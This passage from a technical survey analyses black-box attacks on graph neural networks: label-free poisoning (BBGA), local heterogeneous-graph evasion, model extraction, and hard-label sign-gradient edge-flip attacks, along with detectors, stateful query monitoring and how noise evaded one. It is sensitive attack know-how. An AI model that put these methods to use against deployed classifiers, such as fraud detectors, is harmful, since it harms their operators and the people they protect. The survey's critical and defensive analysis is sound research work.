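Metattack uses pseudo-labels for the nodes under attack, but they come from a surrogate trained on true labels. BBGA, the poisoning attack in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhan and Pei, 2021), needs no true labels, only the graph and the node features.

They designed it after studying where Metattack makes its flips. On Cora, with a budget of 20% of all edges, Metattack made more flips between pairs of training nodes than there were original edges between them. At 25%, the same was true of pairs with one node in the training set. This concentration makes sense for poisoning, because the victim learns its weights from the labelled nodes and their surroundings.

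Metattack is also fragile because it depends on knowing which nodes the victim trains on, as well as their labels. Zhan and Pei trained a GCN on the validation nodes, a different random 10% of the graph, instead of the training nodes Metattack had used. With 20% of the edges changed, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 80.5%.

BBGA spreads its flips more evenly:

1. Group the nodes by spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix, and treat each group as a class.
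2. Split the nodes into $k$ parts. Zhan and Pei used five.
3. For each part, train a surrogate on that part's pseudo-labels for 100 steps. Then compute the meta-gradient of the loss on all the other nodes, using a GCN's predictions as their labels.
4. Convert each meta-gradient into flip scores $S^i(u,v)$, as in Metattack, and combine the $k$ scores for each pair of nodes.
5. Flip the permitted pair with the highest combined score, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

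The clusters are unlabeled and don't have to match the real classes exactly, because the attacker only needs edges that mix groups the victim model would otherwise separate.

The combined score in step 4 is

$$S(u,v)=\begin{cases}\sum_{i=1}^{k}S^i(u,v) & \text{if }\sigma_{uv}<\tilde\sigma,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma_{uv}$ is the standard deviation of the pair's $k$ scores and $\tilde\sigma$ is the median of these deviations over all pairs. Suppose one pair scores 5, 5, 4, 5 and 6, and another scores 40, 0, 0, $-5$ and 0. The second has the higher total, 35 against 25, but nearly all of it comes from one part of the graph. Its standard deviation is 16.6, against 0.6 for the first pair, so a median anywhere between the two would exclude it. The rule is crude, because pairs with large scores also tend to have large deviations, and it can discard strong flips. Even so,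 the attack was weaker without it, and weakest when each flip relied on a single randomly chosen part.

BBGA also does not link nodes whose features overlap too little, because some defences delete such links. The threshold is low, so two papers that share only one word pass if they contain no more than 100 different words between them.

The table shows the share of nodes misclassified by a GCN trained on the poisoned graph, with newly drawn training nodes in each of ten runs. All the attacks satisfied the similarity rule. Metattack used pseudo-labels here, and the random attack only added edges.

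| Graph and share of edges changed | BBGA | Metattack | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora, 20% | 23.9% | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Cora, 80% | 37.1% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Citeseer, 20% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 27.3% |
| Citeseer, 80% | 39.5% | 36.7% | 33.7% |
| Cora-ML, 20% | 30.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| Cora-ML, 80% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 47.7% |

BBGA won every comparison, but these budgets are large: even the 20% budget is four times the usual limit. At that budget, BBGA beat random additions on Cora by only 2.6 points. Its lead was clearest on Cora-ML with 40% of the edges changed, where the error rate was 45.1% against 30.8%. Judging by Zügner and Günnemann's clean error rate of 16.6% for Cora-ML, BBGA lowered accuracy there by about 14 points at the 20% budget and 44 points at the 80% budget.

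The Cora results also show roughly how much the labels help. At 20%, Metattack with true labels caused an error rate of 44.1% when the victim trained on the expected nodes and 19.5% when it trained on others. BBGA caused 23.9% without access to the labels or the training nodes, though its similarity rule may have held it back. Invented labels are therefore much less useful to an attacker than the right ones, but they may be safer to use than true labels for the wrong training nodes.

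### Working from a local view

BBGA needs the whole graph, which an outsider may not be able to see either. The attack in *Blackknife* uses only the links around its targets. It is an evasion attack on heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of nodes and links, such as films connected to actors and directors.

The attacker sees each target's direct links and its neighbours' features, but not the neighbours' other links. The attacker also knows the features of a pool of nodes that the target could be linked to. In the experiments, this pool held the 5% of nodes of each type that most resembled the target's existing neighbours.

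The attacker needs the true label of every target, though not the victim's training labels. The targets were a random 10% of the nodes of the type being classified, the same share that Zhan and Pei used to train their victim models. That is a lot to require for an attack described as strict black-box. Fraudsters know that their own accounts are fraudulent, but a surrogate trained only on fraudulent accounts could not learn to tell them from honest ones. *Blackknife* lists needing a batch of labelled targets as one of the method's limitations.

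The attacker merges the local views into one graph and trains a single surrogate on it, with separate weights for each type of link. Merging adds some information, because the merged graph shows that two films sharing an actor are two links apart. One-link views alone can contain a lot of information about a node's class. In a separate test, a classifier limited to these views was 91.8% accurate on ACM, a network of papers, and 79.5% on DBLP, a network of authors, but only 56.4% on IMDB, a network of films.

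Each change to the graph is a swap that deletes one of the target's links and adds another of the same type, so the target keeps the same number of links of every type. To search for swaps by gradient, the attacker gives each candidate link a selection value $s_i$ between 0 and 1, which sets a fractional edge weight just as a flip probability does in PR-BCD. The objective $J$ is the target's negated margin on the surrogate, and the attacker increases it by projected gradient ascent:

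$$s\leftarrow\Pi\!\left(s+\eta\,\frac{\nabla_sJ}{\lVert\nabla_sJ\rVert_2}\right).$$

Dividing by the gradient's length gives every step length $\eta$ before projection. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the values back between 0 and 1, enforces the budget and balances deletions against additions for each type of link. At the end, the attacker takes the deletions with the highest values and pairs each with an addition of the same type.

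Swaps also reduce the gradient error that comes from an average's growing denominator, because another link loses weight as the new one gains it.

Two further terms in the objective make the changes harder to detect. One penalises new neighbours that resemble the target less than the deleted ones did. The other rewards swaps that fool a classifier trained to recognise altered neighbourhoods. The attacker keeps updating this classifier during the search.

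The table gives the success rate with up to three swaps per target, counting only targets that the victim originally classified correctly. The first five rows show results for different victim architectures without a defence.

| Victim | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAN | 76.3% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| HGT | 84.3% | 69.0% | 63.0% |
| SimpleHGN | 82.5% | 67.5% | 59.8% |
| RE-GNN | 74.2% | 66.5% | 53.8% |
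| SeHGNN | 75.5% | 72.8% | 69.5% |
| HGT, deleting dissimilar new links | 83.3% | 68.2% | 54.2% |
| HGT, with a detector of altered neighbourhoods | 64.7% | 51.0% | 44.8% |
| RoHe, a robust architecture | 68.5% | 61.3% | 66.2% |

A single swap misled between 24% and 58% of targets, depending on the graph and the undefended victim. With one to three swaps allowed, the attack had the highest average success rate in 41 of 45 comparisons with three rival attacks, which could make the same number of individual edge changes. The largest exception was SeHGNN on ACM, where HGAttack succeeded 95.2% of the time. HGAttack uses a surrogate and has access to the whole graph.

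Against HGT, the success rate of random swaps was lower than that of the gradient-based attack by 52.5 points on ACM, 28.0 on DBLP and 24.2 on IMDB, which implies that random swaps still misled roughly 32%, 41% and 39% of targets. On DBLP and IMDB, they therefore achieved more than half of the attack's success rate without gradients.

Deleting new links between dissimilar nodes hardly helped on ACM or DBLP, probably because the attacker chose only from nodes similar to the target's existing neighbours. The detector worked better, cutting the attack's success rate by 18 to 20 points on every graph. The surrogate also cannot account for a defence that repairs the graph using links the attacker cannot see.

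### Copying the victim

In model extraction, an attacker queries the victim and trains a surrogate using its answers as labels. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve extraction methods on ten graphs. The paper studied the theft of commercial models, but an attacker can also use a stolen copy to compute gradients.

All the methods used the same data splits and query budgets. Some could use the graph's real features and links, while others had to generate their own inputs. The main measure is agreement, the share of test nodes to which the copy and the victim assign the same class. A budget of 0.05 allows queries on 5% of the graph's nodes, according to the query counts that Zhao and colleagues list, although an appendix describes budgets as shares of the test set.

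The table shows two of the methods, with a GCN as the victim. CEGA chooses which real nodes to query by their centrality in the graph and the uncertainty of predictions, measured by entropy. DFEA-II queries synthetic graphs and uses only the predicted classes.

| Budget | Queries on Cora (approx.) | CEGA, Cora | DFEA-II, Cora | CEGA, CiteSeer | DFEA-II, CiteSeer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
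| 0.05 | 135 | 78.4% | 79.9% | 68.6% | 76.9% |
| 0.10 | 270 | 86.5% | 84.1% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| 0.25 | 680 | 91.5% | 88.5% | 83.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.50 | 1,350 | 92.5% | 93.1% | 86.3% | 90.1% |
| 1.00 | 2,700 | 93.7% | 96.8% | 87.2% | 93.6% |

Most of the improvement comes early. A simpler method reached 68.5% agreement on Cora with 54 queries. DFEA-II's results show that hard labels can be enough to copy the victim, and that the attacker may not need the real graph to do so. The attacker still needs that graph to choose which of its edges to flip.

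Copying is less reliable on some other graphs. On Computers, a network of products bought together, CEGA averaged 54.1% agreement at the full budget, with a standard deviation of 33 points over three runs. On RomanEmpire, where linked nodes usually belong to different classes, the best methods using real data reached 77% at a budget of 0.25.

CEGA and DFEA-II need little computing time. On an Nvidia A100 graphics card, CEGA took 1.1 minutes on Cora and 1.8 on PubMed at the full budget, while DFEA-II took 0.8 and 1.1. Another method, which trains an extra model to reconstruct links, took 90 minutes on Cora and more than 16 hours on a larger network of physicists. On Cora, its surrogate agreed with the victim 88.5% of the time, less often than CEGA's. Zhao and colleagues ran the victims themselves, so these times exclude the network delays and rate limits that an attacker would face when using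 a commercial service.

The attacker may not know the victim's architecture, but a surrogate with the same architecture is not always the best one. Zhao and colleagues tested every combination of GCN, GAT (which learns how much weight to give each neighbour) and GraphSAGE (which samples neighbours and learns how to combine their features). On OGB-arXiv, with a budget of 0.25, agreement was as follows:

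| Victim | GCN copy | GAT copy | GraphSAGE copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 83.1% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| GAT | 44.9% | 80.7% | 90.9% |
| GraphSAGE | 41.9% | 71.4% | 90.3% |

A GraphSAGE model copied the GAT victim better than another GAT did, agreeing with it on 90.9% of nodes compared with 80.7%. On RomanEmpire, GraphSAGE was the best copy of all three victims. This suggests that an architecture's ability to fit the victim's outputs matters as well as its similarity to the victim. A wrong guess about the architecture can still produce a poor copy, since a GCN agreed with the same GAT victim on only 44.9% of nodes. The attacker can check for this by holding back some of the victim's outputs and testing several copies on them.

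### Agreement on labels and agreement on gradients

Even if a copy's predictions closely match the victim's, its gradients may still identify the wrong edges to change. This is because a predicted class gives only the sign of each margin, while an attacker needs to know how the margin would change when an edge is changed.

Suppose the victim and the copy both compute a target's margin by averaging one score per node over the target and its neighbours. The target and its only neighbour score $+1$ in both models. The attacker can link the target to node P, which scores $-1$ in the victim and $-3$ in the copy, or to node Q, which scores $-3$ in the victim and $-1$ in the copy. Both models place P and Q in the other class, so their labels agree. In the copy, the margin's gradient is $-2$ for the link to P and $-1$ for the link to Q, so the attacker chooses P. The victim's margin falls only to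 $1/3$, and it still classifies the target correctly. Linking to Q would have lowered the margin to $-1/3$ and made the victim misclassify the target.

Soft-label queries would reveal this difference, but two models can return identical scores and still respond differently to an attack. One model might give 90% of the weight to a node's own score and 10% to its neighbours' average, while another does the reverse. If every node has the same score as its neighbours, the two models produce identical outputs for the whole graph. If an attacker then links a node that scores $+1$ and has one neighbour to a node that scores $-1$, the first node's margin falls to 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second. A second such link makes the second model misclassify the node, while the first still has a margin of 0.87. Queries on the unaltered graph could not have revealed this difference, because that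 graph had no edges between nodes with different scores.

Zhao and colleagues' tests of watermarks show that copies can differ from the victim on unusual inputs, though they did not compare gradients. A watermark is a set of secret inputs for which the owner trains the model to give chosen answers. On the Computers dataset, one watermarked victim gave all the chosen answers but its copies gave none, even though their median agreement with the victim on ordinary nodes was 84.3%.

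### What the attacker pays

BBGA needs no labels, but it requires extra training. On Cora, a 20% budget allows 1,013 flips. Training five surrogates for 100 steps each before every flip takes about 507,000 steps in total, five times as many as Metattack would need. Zhan and Pei report no running times, but they give the attack's complexity as $O(k\cdot T\cdot N^2)$, plus $O(N^3)$ for the clustering, where $k$ is the number of surrogates, $T$ the number of training steps and $N$ the number of nodes. The first term covers only one flip, so the total computation also grows with the budget.

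The local attack in *Blackknife* needs only one trained surrogate for all its targets, but it requires a separate search for each. Its main drawback is lower-quality gradients, because the surrogate is trained without most of the graph that the victim's predictions depend on.

An attacker who copies the victim model needs to query it only while building the copy. On Cora, about 680 queries produced a copy with 91.5% agreement. That is a lot of queries for misclassifying one node, but fewer than seven per target if the attacker has a hundred targets, and every search for flips can then run offline. The copy is useful only while it still resembles the victim, so the attacker may have to repeat the queries if the operator retrains the model. An operator who watches for copying may also cut off the queries before the copy is complete.

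## The case for queries: the sign of the gradient from predicted labels

A surrogate that matches the victim's labels can still rank the wrong edge first. An attacker who queries the victim with an altered graph gets an output that reflects the victim's real architecture, weights and preprocessing, and needs no training data to do so. The case for query attacks is that only the victim's outputs can locate its decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

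A hard-label query returns only the predicted class. Most single flips leave the class unchanged, so the label usually doesn't reveal whether a flip moved the graph towards the boundary or away from it. The attacker can learn more by querying close to the boundary, where a slight change of direction can decide which class an input falls into. A single label there reveals whether the change brought the boundary nearer. By testing many random changes this way, the attacker can estimate a gradient without seeing a score.

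### Origins in image attacks

The method was first developed for image classifiers. Suppose an attacker starts from a correctly classified image and moves in some direction $\theta$. Let $g(\theta)$ be the distance at which the predicted class changes. The best direction is the one with the smallest $g$. The OPT attack measured $g$ by binary search and used the differences between measurements to form a zeroth-order estimate of its gradient. Each measurement took tens of queries, and attacking one image could take 20,000.

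*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) compares two directions by measuring the distance to the boundary in only one of them. Once the attacker knows $g(\theta)$, they move exactly that far in a slightly different direction, $\theta+\epsilon u$, and query the result. If the class has changed, the boundary is closer in the new direction; otherwise it is farther away. One query therefore gives the sign of $g(\theta+\epsilon u)-g(\theta)$. Sign-OPT does this for 200 random vectors $u$, multiplies each by its sign, adds them up, and steps in the opposite direction. It found a small enough perturbation for 50% of ImageNet photographs within 30,000 queries, compared with 14% for OPT.

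Optimisers that use only gradient signs already existed. *signSGD* (2018) compresses a gradient by reducing each entry to its sign. The trainer of a neural network has the full gradient and discards the magnitudes, whereas a hard-label attacker would need extra queries to estimate them. Sign-OPT keeps the magnitudes of the entries of $u$, which require no queries because the attacker generated $u$. Cheng and colleagues found that also discarding these magnitudes slowed the attack.

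Hard-label attacks on images now need far fewer queries. DPAttack, introduced by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, misled a standard ImageNet classifier on 66% of images within 100 queries and on 97.5% within 1,000. Against four commercial image-labelling services, it took about 20 queries per successful image. Forcing a particular wrong class is harder. On the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) succeeded 81.0% of the time within 5,000 queries, compared with 8.0% for Sign-OPT. Both attacks are less effective against adversarial training, which exposes a classifier to perturbed images as it learns. It cut GuidedRay's success rate to 5.7%, and with it in place DPAttack misled only about half of the ImageNet images within 1,000 queries.

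Both of these newer attacks assign a plus or minus sign to every pixel value, flip the signs of whole blocks, and keep the changes that bring the boundary closer, without estimating a gradient. They also use the structure of images. DPAttack keeps neighbouring pixels with the same sign together, and GuidedRay starts from rotated, cropped or recoloured pictures of the target class. An adjacency matrix has no natural equivalent of neighbouring pixels, because the order of its rows is arbitrary. But both papers attribute much of their improvement to a better starting direction, which matters for graphs too.

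### A boundary distance for graphs

Mu, Wang and colleagues (2021) adapted Sign-OPT to graph classification in *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*. Their attacker submits a whole graph to a trained victim model, receives only the predicted class, and tries to change that class with as few edge flips and queries as possible.

Pixels can change by small amounts, but edges can't. Mu and colleagues therefore give each pair of nodes a value $\Theta_i$ between 0 and 1 and flip the pair if its value is at least 0.5. Together the values form a vector, which the attacker scales to length 1 and then multiplies by a number $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, more values reach 0.5 and the flips accumulate, starting with the pairs that have the largest values. The boundary distance is the $\lambda$ at which the class first changes:

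$$g(\Theta)=\min\{\lambda>0:\ f(h(A,\lambda\bar\Theta))\neq y_0\}.$$

Here $\bar\Theta$ is the scaled vector, $h$ applies the flips to the adjacency matrix $A$, $f$ is the victim and $y_0$ is the original class.

A short distance does not guarantee few flips. The vectors $(0.61, 0.35)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ have the same length, but the first flips one pair and the second flips two. Mu and colleagues therefore minimise a different quantity:

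$$p(\Theta)=\sum_i \mathrm{clip}\big(g(\Theta)\bar\Theta_i-0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big).$$

The clip function sets negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1. Ideally the attacker would minimise the number of values that reach 0.5, but a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The objective $p$ instead sums how far the values exceed 0.5.

This substitution has a side effect that is easiest to see at the boundary. The class can change only when another pair flips, so the pair that completes the change has a value of exactly 0.5 at that point and adds nothing to $p$. If its entry in $\Theta$ is $\Theta_c$, then

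$$p(\Theta)=\frac12\sum_{i\ \text{flipped}}\left(\frac{\Theta_i}{\Theta_c}-1\right),$$

as long as no entry is more than three times $\Theta_c$. In other words, $p$ measures how unequal the flipped entries are. If all the entries in the graph are equal, every pair flips at once. Provided that this changes the class, $p$ is then 0, its lowest possible value, even though the attacker has flipped everything.

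Reducing $p$ can still remove unnecessary flips. Suppose the class changes once pairs 1 and 2 have flipped, and pair 3 has no effect. With entries of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, pair 2 flips last, so all three pairs flip and $p$ is 0.3. If the attacker lowers the third entry to 0.49, the class changes after only two flips, before pair 3 flips, and $p$ is 0.2. However, the method needs to start with a reasonably small set of flips.

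### Finding a starting direction

The attacker first needs to find any set of flips that changes the predicted class. A graph with 30 nodes has 435 pairs of nodes, and therefore $2^{435}$ possible sets of flips. Mu and colleagues narrow the search by dividing the graph into clusters of densely linked nodes with the Louvain algorithm, a standard community-detection method.

1. In a cluster of $N_c$ nodes, choose a random share of the node pairs, flip that many at random and query the victim.
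2. Repeat this $5N_c$ times, then do the same in the other clusters. Keep the smallest set of flips that changed the class.
3. If no cluster yields a change, try the pairs that connect two clusters, and finally the whole graph.
4. Use binary search to find the boundary between the original graph and the altered one. Query the midpoint, keep the half of the interval in which the class changes, and stop when the interval is short enough.

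Mu and colleagues reason that flips within one part of the graph push the prediction in the same direction, while scattered flips interfere with one another.

The binary search finds a point where the class changes, but it may not be the nearest one, because the class can change and change back along the way. Cheng and colleagues note the same problem for images and recommend a finer search first unless the attacker is already close to the boundary.

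### One query per comparison

The attacker next needs to know whether a small random change $\mu u$ to the direction raises or lowers $p$. Sign-OPT compares two directions at the same distance, whereas Mu and colleagues compare them at the same value of $p$.

For a given direction, $p$ increases with $\lambda$ once any value exceeds 0.5. The attacker can calculate $p$ for any $\lambda$ by arithmetic, and so can find the point $g^*$ at which the new direction has the same $p$ as the old one without querying the victim. A single query at $g^*$ then determines the sign. It is $-1$ if the class has already changed there, because the new direction then crosses the boundary at a lower value of $p$, and $+1$ otherwise.

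Take two node pairs, and suppose that the class changes only if both flip. The old direction is $(0.866, 0.5)$. The second value reaches 0.5 at $\lambda=1$, so $g=1$ and $p=0.866-0.5=0.366$. The new direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$. To find where it has the same $p$, the attacker solves

$$(0.8\lambda-0.5)+(0.6\lambda-0.5)=0.366,$$

which gives $g^*=0.976$. The values there are 0.78 and 0.59, so both pairs flip. The victim returns a different class and the sign is $-1$.

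The answer is correct. In the new direction the class changes at $\lambda=0.833$, where $p$ is 0.167. But both the old and new directions flip two pairs, so the attacker has lowered $p$ by more than half without reducing the number of flips. No direction in this example could flip fewer than two.

One sign says little about any particular node pair, so Mu and colleagues test $Q=100$ random directions and average the results:

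$$\hat\nabla p(\Theta)=\frac1Q\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{p(\Theta+\mu u_q)-p(\Theta)}{\mu}\,u_q\right),\qquad \Theta\leftarrow\Theta-\eta\,\hat\nabla p(\Theta).$$

The sign applies to each entry separately, $\mu$ is 0.1, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each query gives one estimate per node pair of whether raising that pair's value would raise $p$. Unlike Sign-OPT, the formula discards the magnitudes of the entries of $u_q$.

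The votes are more reliable when fewer pairs affect $p$. In a graph with 431 equally important pairs, a single vote on a pair would be right 51.5% of the time, and the average of 100 votes would have the right sign about 62% of the time. If only ten pairs mattered, the average would have the right sign for about 98% of those ten, while the entries for the other 421 would be random. An attack that starts from a small set is closer to the second case, because small changes in direction generally affect $p$ only through the pairs that flip.

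### What the attack achieved

Mu and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of small graphs. The last column below gives the number of node pairs in a graph of average size.

| Dataset | What a graph represents | Classes | Average nodes | Average edges | Node pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COIL | An image of an object | 100 | 21.5 | 54.2 | 221 |
| IMDB | A network of actors | 2 | 19.8 | 96.5 | 186 |
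| NCI1 | A molecule | 2 | 29.9 | 32.3 | 431 |

Mu and colleagues mainly attacked the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' features and passes the sum through a small neural network. GIN classified 77% to 78% of test graphs correctly, and they attacked only the correctly classified ones, which were 304 graphs from COIL, 77 from IMDB and 318 from NCI1. They also attacked SAG, which uses learned attention scores to decide which nodes to keep, and GUNet, which shrinks the graph and then expands it again. They left out COIL for these two models because the models' accuracy on it was only 43% and 31%.

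The table below combines their tests of the starting search and the one-query comparison, both against GIN with a budget of 0.2. Judging by the query counts, the attacks in the first two rows for each dataset stop before the gradient steps begin.

| Dataset | Method | Success rate | Average flips | Queries | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COIL | Random search of the whole graph | 84% | 14.5 | 339 | 29 s |
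| COIL | Cluster search | 89% | 8.9 | 175 | 3 s |
| COIL | Full attack | 92% | 4.3 | 1,622 | 121 s |
| COIL | Full attack without the one-query test | 92% | 4.4 | 9,859 | 809 s |
| IMDB | Random search of the whole graph | 57% | 17.6 | 308 | 19 s |
| IMDB | Cluster search | 79% | 17.3 | 293 | 6 s |
| IMDB | Full attack | 82% | 16.2 | 1,800 | 110 s |
| IMDB | Full attack without the one-query test | 82% | 16.1 | 12,943 | 788 s |
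| NCI1 | Random search of the whole graph | 59% | 43.1 | 463 | 50 s |
| NCI1 | Cluster search | 88% | 12.6 | 437 | 8 s |
| NCI1 | Full attack | 89% | 7.2 | 1,822 | 164 s |
| NCI1 | Full attack without the one-query test | 89% | 7.6 | 10,305 | 1,071 s |

The one-query test reduced queries by 82% to 86% without changing the success rate. These savings imply that each binary search it replaced would have taken roughly seven to nine queries.

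The gradient steps mainly reduce the number of flips and add little to the success rate. Cluster search alone succeeded on 79% to 89% of the graphs, and the gradient steps raised that by only one to three percentage points, using about 1,400 to 1,500 further queries per graph. They cut the average number of flips by about half on COIL and by 43% on NCI1, but by only 6% on IMDB.

The benefit of cluster search also varied by dataset. On NCI1 it raised the success rate from 59% to 88% and reduced the average number of flips from 43.1 to 12.6. On COIL the success rate rose by only five percentage points, though the search took half as many queries. The best search order also depended on the graphs. About 76% of the starting directions on COIL came from within a single cluster. On IMDB, whose graphs are much denser, most came from the pairs between clusters, and searching those first took slightly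 fewer queries.

Mu and colleagues compared the full sign-gradient attack with two baselines that used about the same number of queries. The first, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning to choose which node pairs to flip. On IMDB, with a budget of 0.15, it misled the classifier on fewer than 40% of graphs, compared with 72% for the sign-gradient attack. It also took 7,291 seconds per graph, compared with 110. The second baseline repeatedly flips a random number of pairs and keeps the smallest set that succeeds. It was the fastest of the three on IMDB, at 88 seconds, but it misled the classifier on only 9.25% of COIL graphs at a budget of 0.2.

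That last figure is hard to reconcile with the table. Random search of the whole graph follows almost the same procedure, yet it misled 84% of COIL graphs with about a fifth of the queries. Other figures conflict too. The paper's introduction reports a success rate of around 92% on NCI1 with a budget of 0.1, against about 75% for RL-S2V. The detailed results report 89% with twice that budget, though a larger budget should not make the attack weaker. The counts of added and deleted edges add up to 20.5 on IMDB and 14.0 on NCI1, but the average numbers of flips are 16.2 and 7.2. The attack's exact lead over random search depends on these figures, but the comparison with and without the one-query test does not.

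The counts still show a plausible pattern. The attack deleted more edges than it added on the dense IMDB graphs (12.0 deleted, 8.5 added) and mostly added edges on the sparse NCI1 molecules (1.1 deleted, 12.8 added).

### Detecting the altered graphs

Mu and colleagues tried two defences. For the first, they trained GNNs to tell altered graphs from normal ones. With a budget of 0.2, a GIN detector trained on examples of the same attack missed 48% of the altered graphs on COIL, 39% on NCI1 and 13% on IMDB. The detector missed fewer graphs on datasets where the attack made more flips, with the most flips on IMDB and the fewest on COIL.

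The best detector on NCI1 missed 25% of altered graphs and wrongly flagged 20% of normal ones. If one submitted graph in a hundred were adversarial, about 96% of its alarms would be false, which would make it hard to use. The detector also benefited from training on examples of the same attack. Detectors that Mu and colleagues trained on a different, white-box attack missed around 70% of the altered NCI1 graphs.

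These tests cover only the finished graph, but the attacker submits well over a thousand others before reaching it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) points out that hard-label attacks need many highly similar queries, often up to tens of thousands. Stateful detection looks for such series instead of judging each input separately. Under this approach, a customer who submitted 1,800 variants of one molecule would stand out even if each variant looked harmless.

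Attacks on image classifiers have evaded some stateful detectors. Blacklight, which compares fingerprints of recent queries, caught the standard version of DPAttack in about three quarters of trials. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to DPAttack's queries, Blacklight caught none of them, and the attack still succeeded on 43% of images within 100 queries. Noise is harder to add to a graph because the smallest change is a whole edge, and an extra flip may change the class the attacker is trying to test.

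The other defence is meant to remove the attacker's changes. It breaks the adjacency matrix into components by singular value decomposition and rebuilds the graph from the largest ones, on the assumption that edge flips mostly affect the small components, which contain little of the graph's overall structure. Keeping more than about 35% of the components preserved accuracy but left the attack's success rate fairly high. Keeping fewer weakened the attack but could also reduce accuracy, especially on COIL and NCI1. Even with 95% of the components removed, the victim model still misclassified up to 40% of the altered NCI1 graphs.

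Mu and colleagues appear to have built those graphs against the undefended victim and filtered them afterwards. An attacker who queried the defended model would see the filter's effect in the answers and could search for flips that survive it, so the defence might do worse in practice. Surrogate attackers have no such feedback unless they guess the defence and build it into their own model.

### How much the budget allows

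Mu and colleagues describe the budget as a share of the graph's edges, but their formula divides the number of changed entries in the adjacency matrix by $N(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of nodes. Each flip changes two entries, so the formula gives the share of all node pairs, connected or not, that the attacker has flipped.

The difference is large in sparse graphs. An average NCI1 molecule has 32 edges but 431 node pairs, so a budget of 0.2 allows 86 flips, enough to delete every edge and have more than 50 flips left. The same budget allows about 44 flips on COIL, where the average graph has 54 edges, and 37 on IMDB, where it has 97.

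The attack used much less than this on average, but its flips still amounted to about 8% of the number of edges on COIL, 17% on IMDB and 22% on NCI1, all above the usual 5% limit. The attack also doesn't check whether the altered graph is realistic. Atoms can form only a limited number of bonds, so a molecule with a dozen added bonds may be chemically impossible. In *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network*, Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2023) object that an attacker can't rewire links between other people's accounts on a social network, and they adapt the method to add new nodes instead.

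### What the convergence proof guarantees

Mu and colleagues describe their attack as having a convergence guarantee. Their theorem bounds the expected length of the gradient of $p$ after $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla p(\Theta)\rVert_2=O\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,L}{\sqrt T}+\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt Q}\sqrt{Q+d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of node pairs and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. A gradient near zero would mean that small changes of direction no longer help. More steps shrink the first term but not the second, which comes from the noise in the votes. The bound therefore does not guarantee that the gradient approaches zero, however long the attack runs. Cheng and colleagues' bound for Sign-OPT has a similar leftover term, $d/\sqrt Q$.

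The leftover term is also too large to be informative at the settings used. The proof assumes that the gradient's length is at most $\sigma$. With 431 node pairs, 100 directions and the constants from the proof, the leftover term alone is about $27\sigma$, so the theorem allows a gradient about 27 times longer than the assumed maximum. Bringing the term below $\sigma$ would take about 14,000 queries per step. The attack uses 100 per step and, judging by its query total, runs for only around 15 steps.

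The assumption that the gradient changes smoothly fails even in the example with two node pairs. As the two entries approach each other, $p$ falls steadily to zero, then rises as soon as they cross, so its slope changes abruptly at the minimum. Mu and colleagues checked only the assumed ceiling on the gradient's length. On five IMDB graphs with 13 to 60 nodes, the length stayed at around 0.1, which supports the ceiling, with no sign of the gradient shrinking towards zero.

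The attack may still work. The evidence for this is experimental, and it depends on how the attack compares with simpler ways of using the same queries.

### Cheaper searches the experiments left out

These graphs are small enough for an attacker to try every flip one at a time. A graph of average size has between 186 and 431 node pairs, so this takes that many queries, compared with 1,622 to 1,822 for the full attack. If any single flip changes the class, this search will find it, and no attack can use fewer flips. Mu and colleagues did not include this baseline, so it is unclear how many of their targets needed more than one flip. The average of 4.3 flips on COIL suggests that some graphs there may have needed only one.

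Trying every flip takes many more queries when one flip is not enough to change the class. The average NCI1 molecule has more than 92,000 possible pairs of flips, and hard labels don't show which single flips came closest. The sign-gradient attack has an advantage here because it gets information from every query near the boundary, even when no single flip changes the class.

An attacker could also trim the starting set more directly, by undoing its flips one at a time, querying the victim after each, and restoring a flip only if the original class returns. Cluster search produces a successful set of 9 to 17 flips on average, so one pass would take 9 to 17 queries, compared with the 1,400 or more that the gradient steps use for the same purpose. This pruning can only remove flips, whereas the gradient steps can also replace them, so it might end with a larger set. But the attacker could repeat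 it from dozens of different starting sets with the same number of queries. The experiments don't include this comparison, so they can't establish that the gradient steps are worth the extra queries on small graphs.

Trying every flip becomes impractical on larger graphs, since a graph with 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs. The sign-gradient attack would still need only 100 queries per step, but each query would give much less information about any one pair if many pairs mattered. Mu and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets whose graphs average 20 to 30 nodes, so their results don't show whether it would work on much larger graphs.

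The experiments also omit surrogate attacks, so they can't show whether querying the victim works better than copying it. An attacker can combine the two, as *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) does for images by adding gradients from surrogate models to the random directions that Sign-OPT tests. The attacker needs fewer random guesses if a surrogate's gradient points roughly the right way, and can still use the victim's answers to correct a wrong one, which an entirely offline attack can't do.

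## Query attacks that use the victim's scores, rewards or a fitted model

With soft-label queries, an attacker can measure the effect of a flip even far from the decision boundary. Some attacks use these measurements to estimate a gradient. Others use their queries for a better search instead, which sometimes works even without scores.

### Measuring one flip at a time

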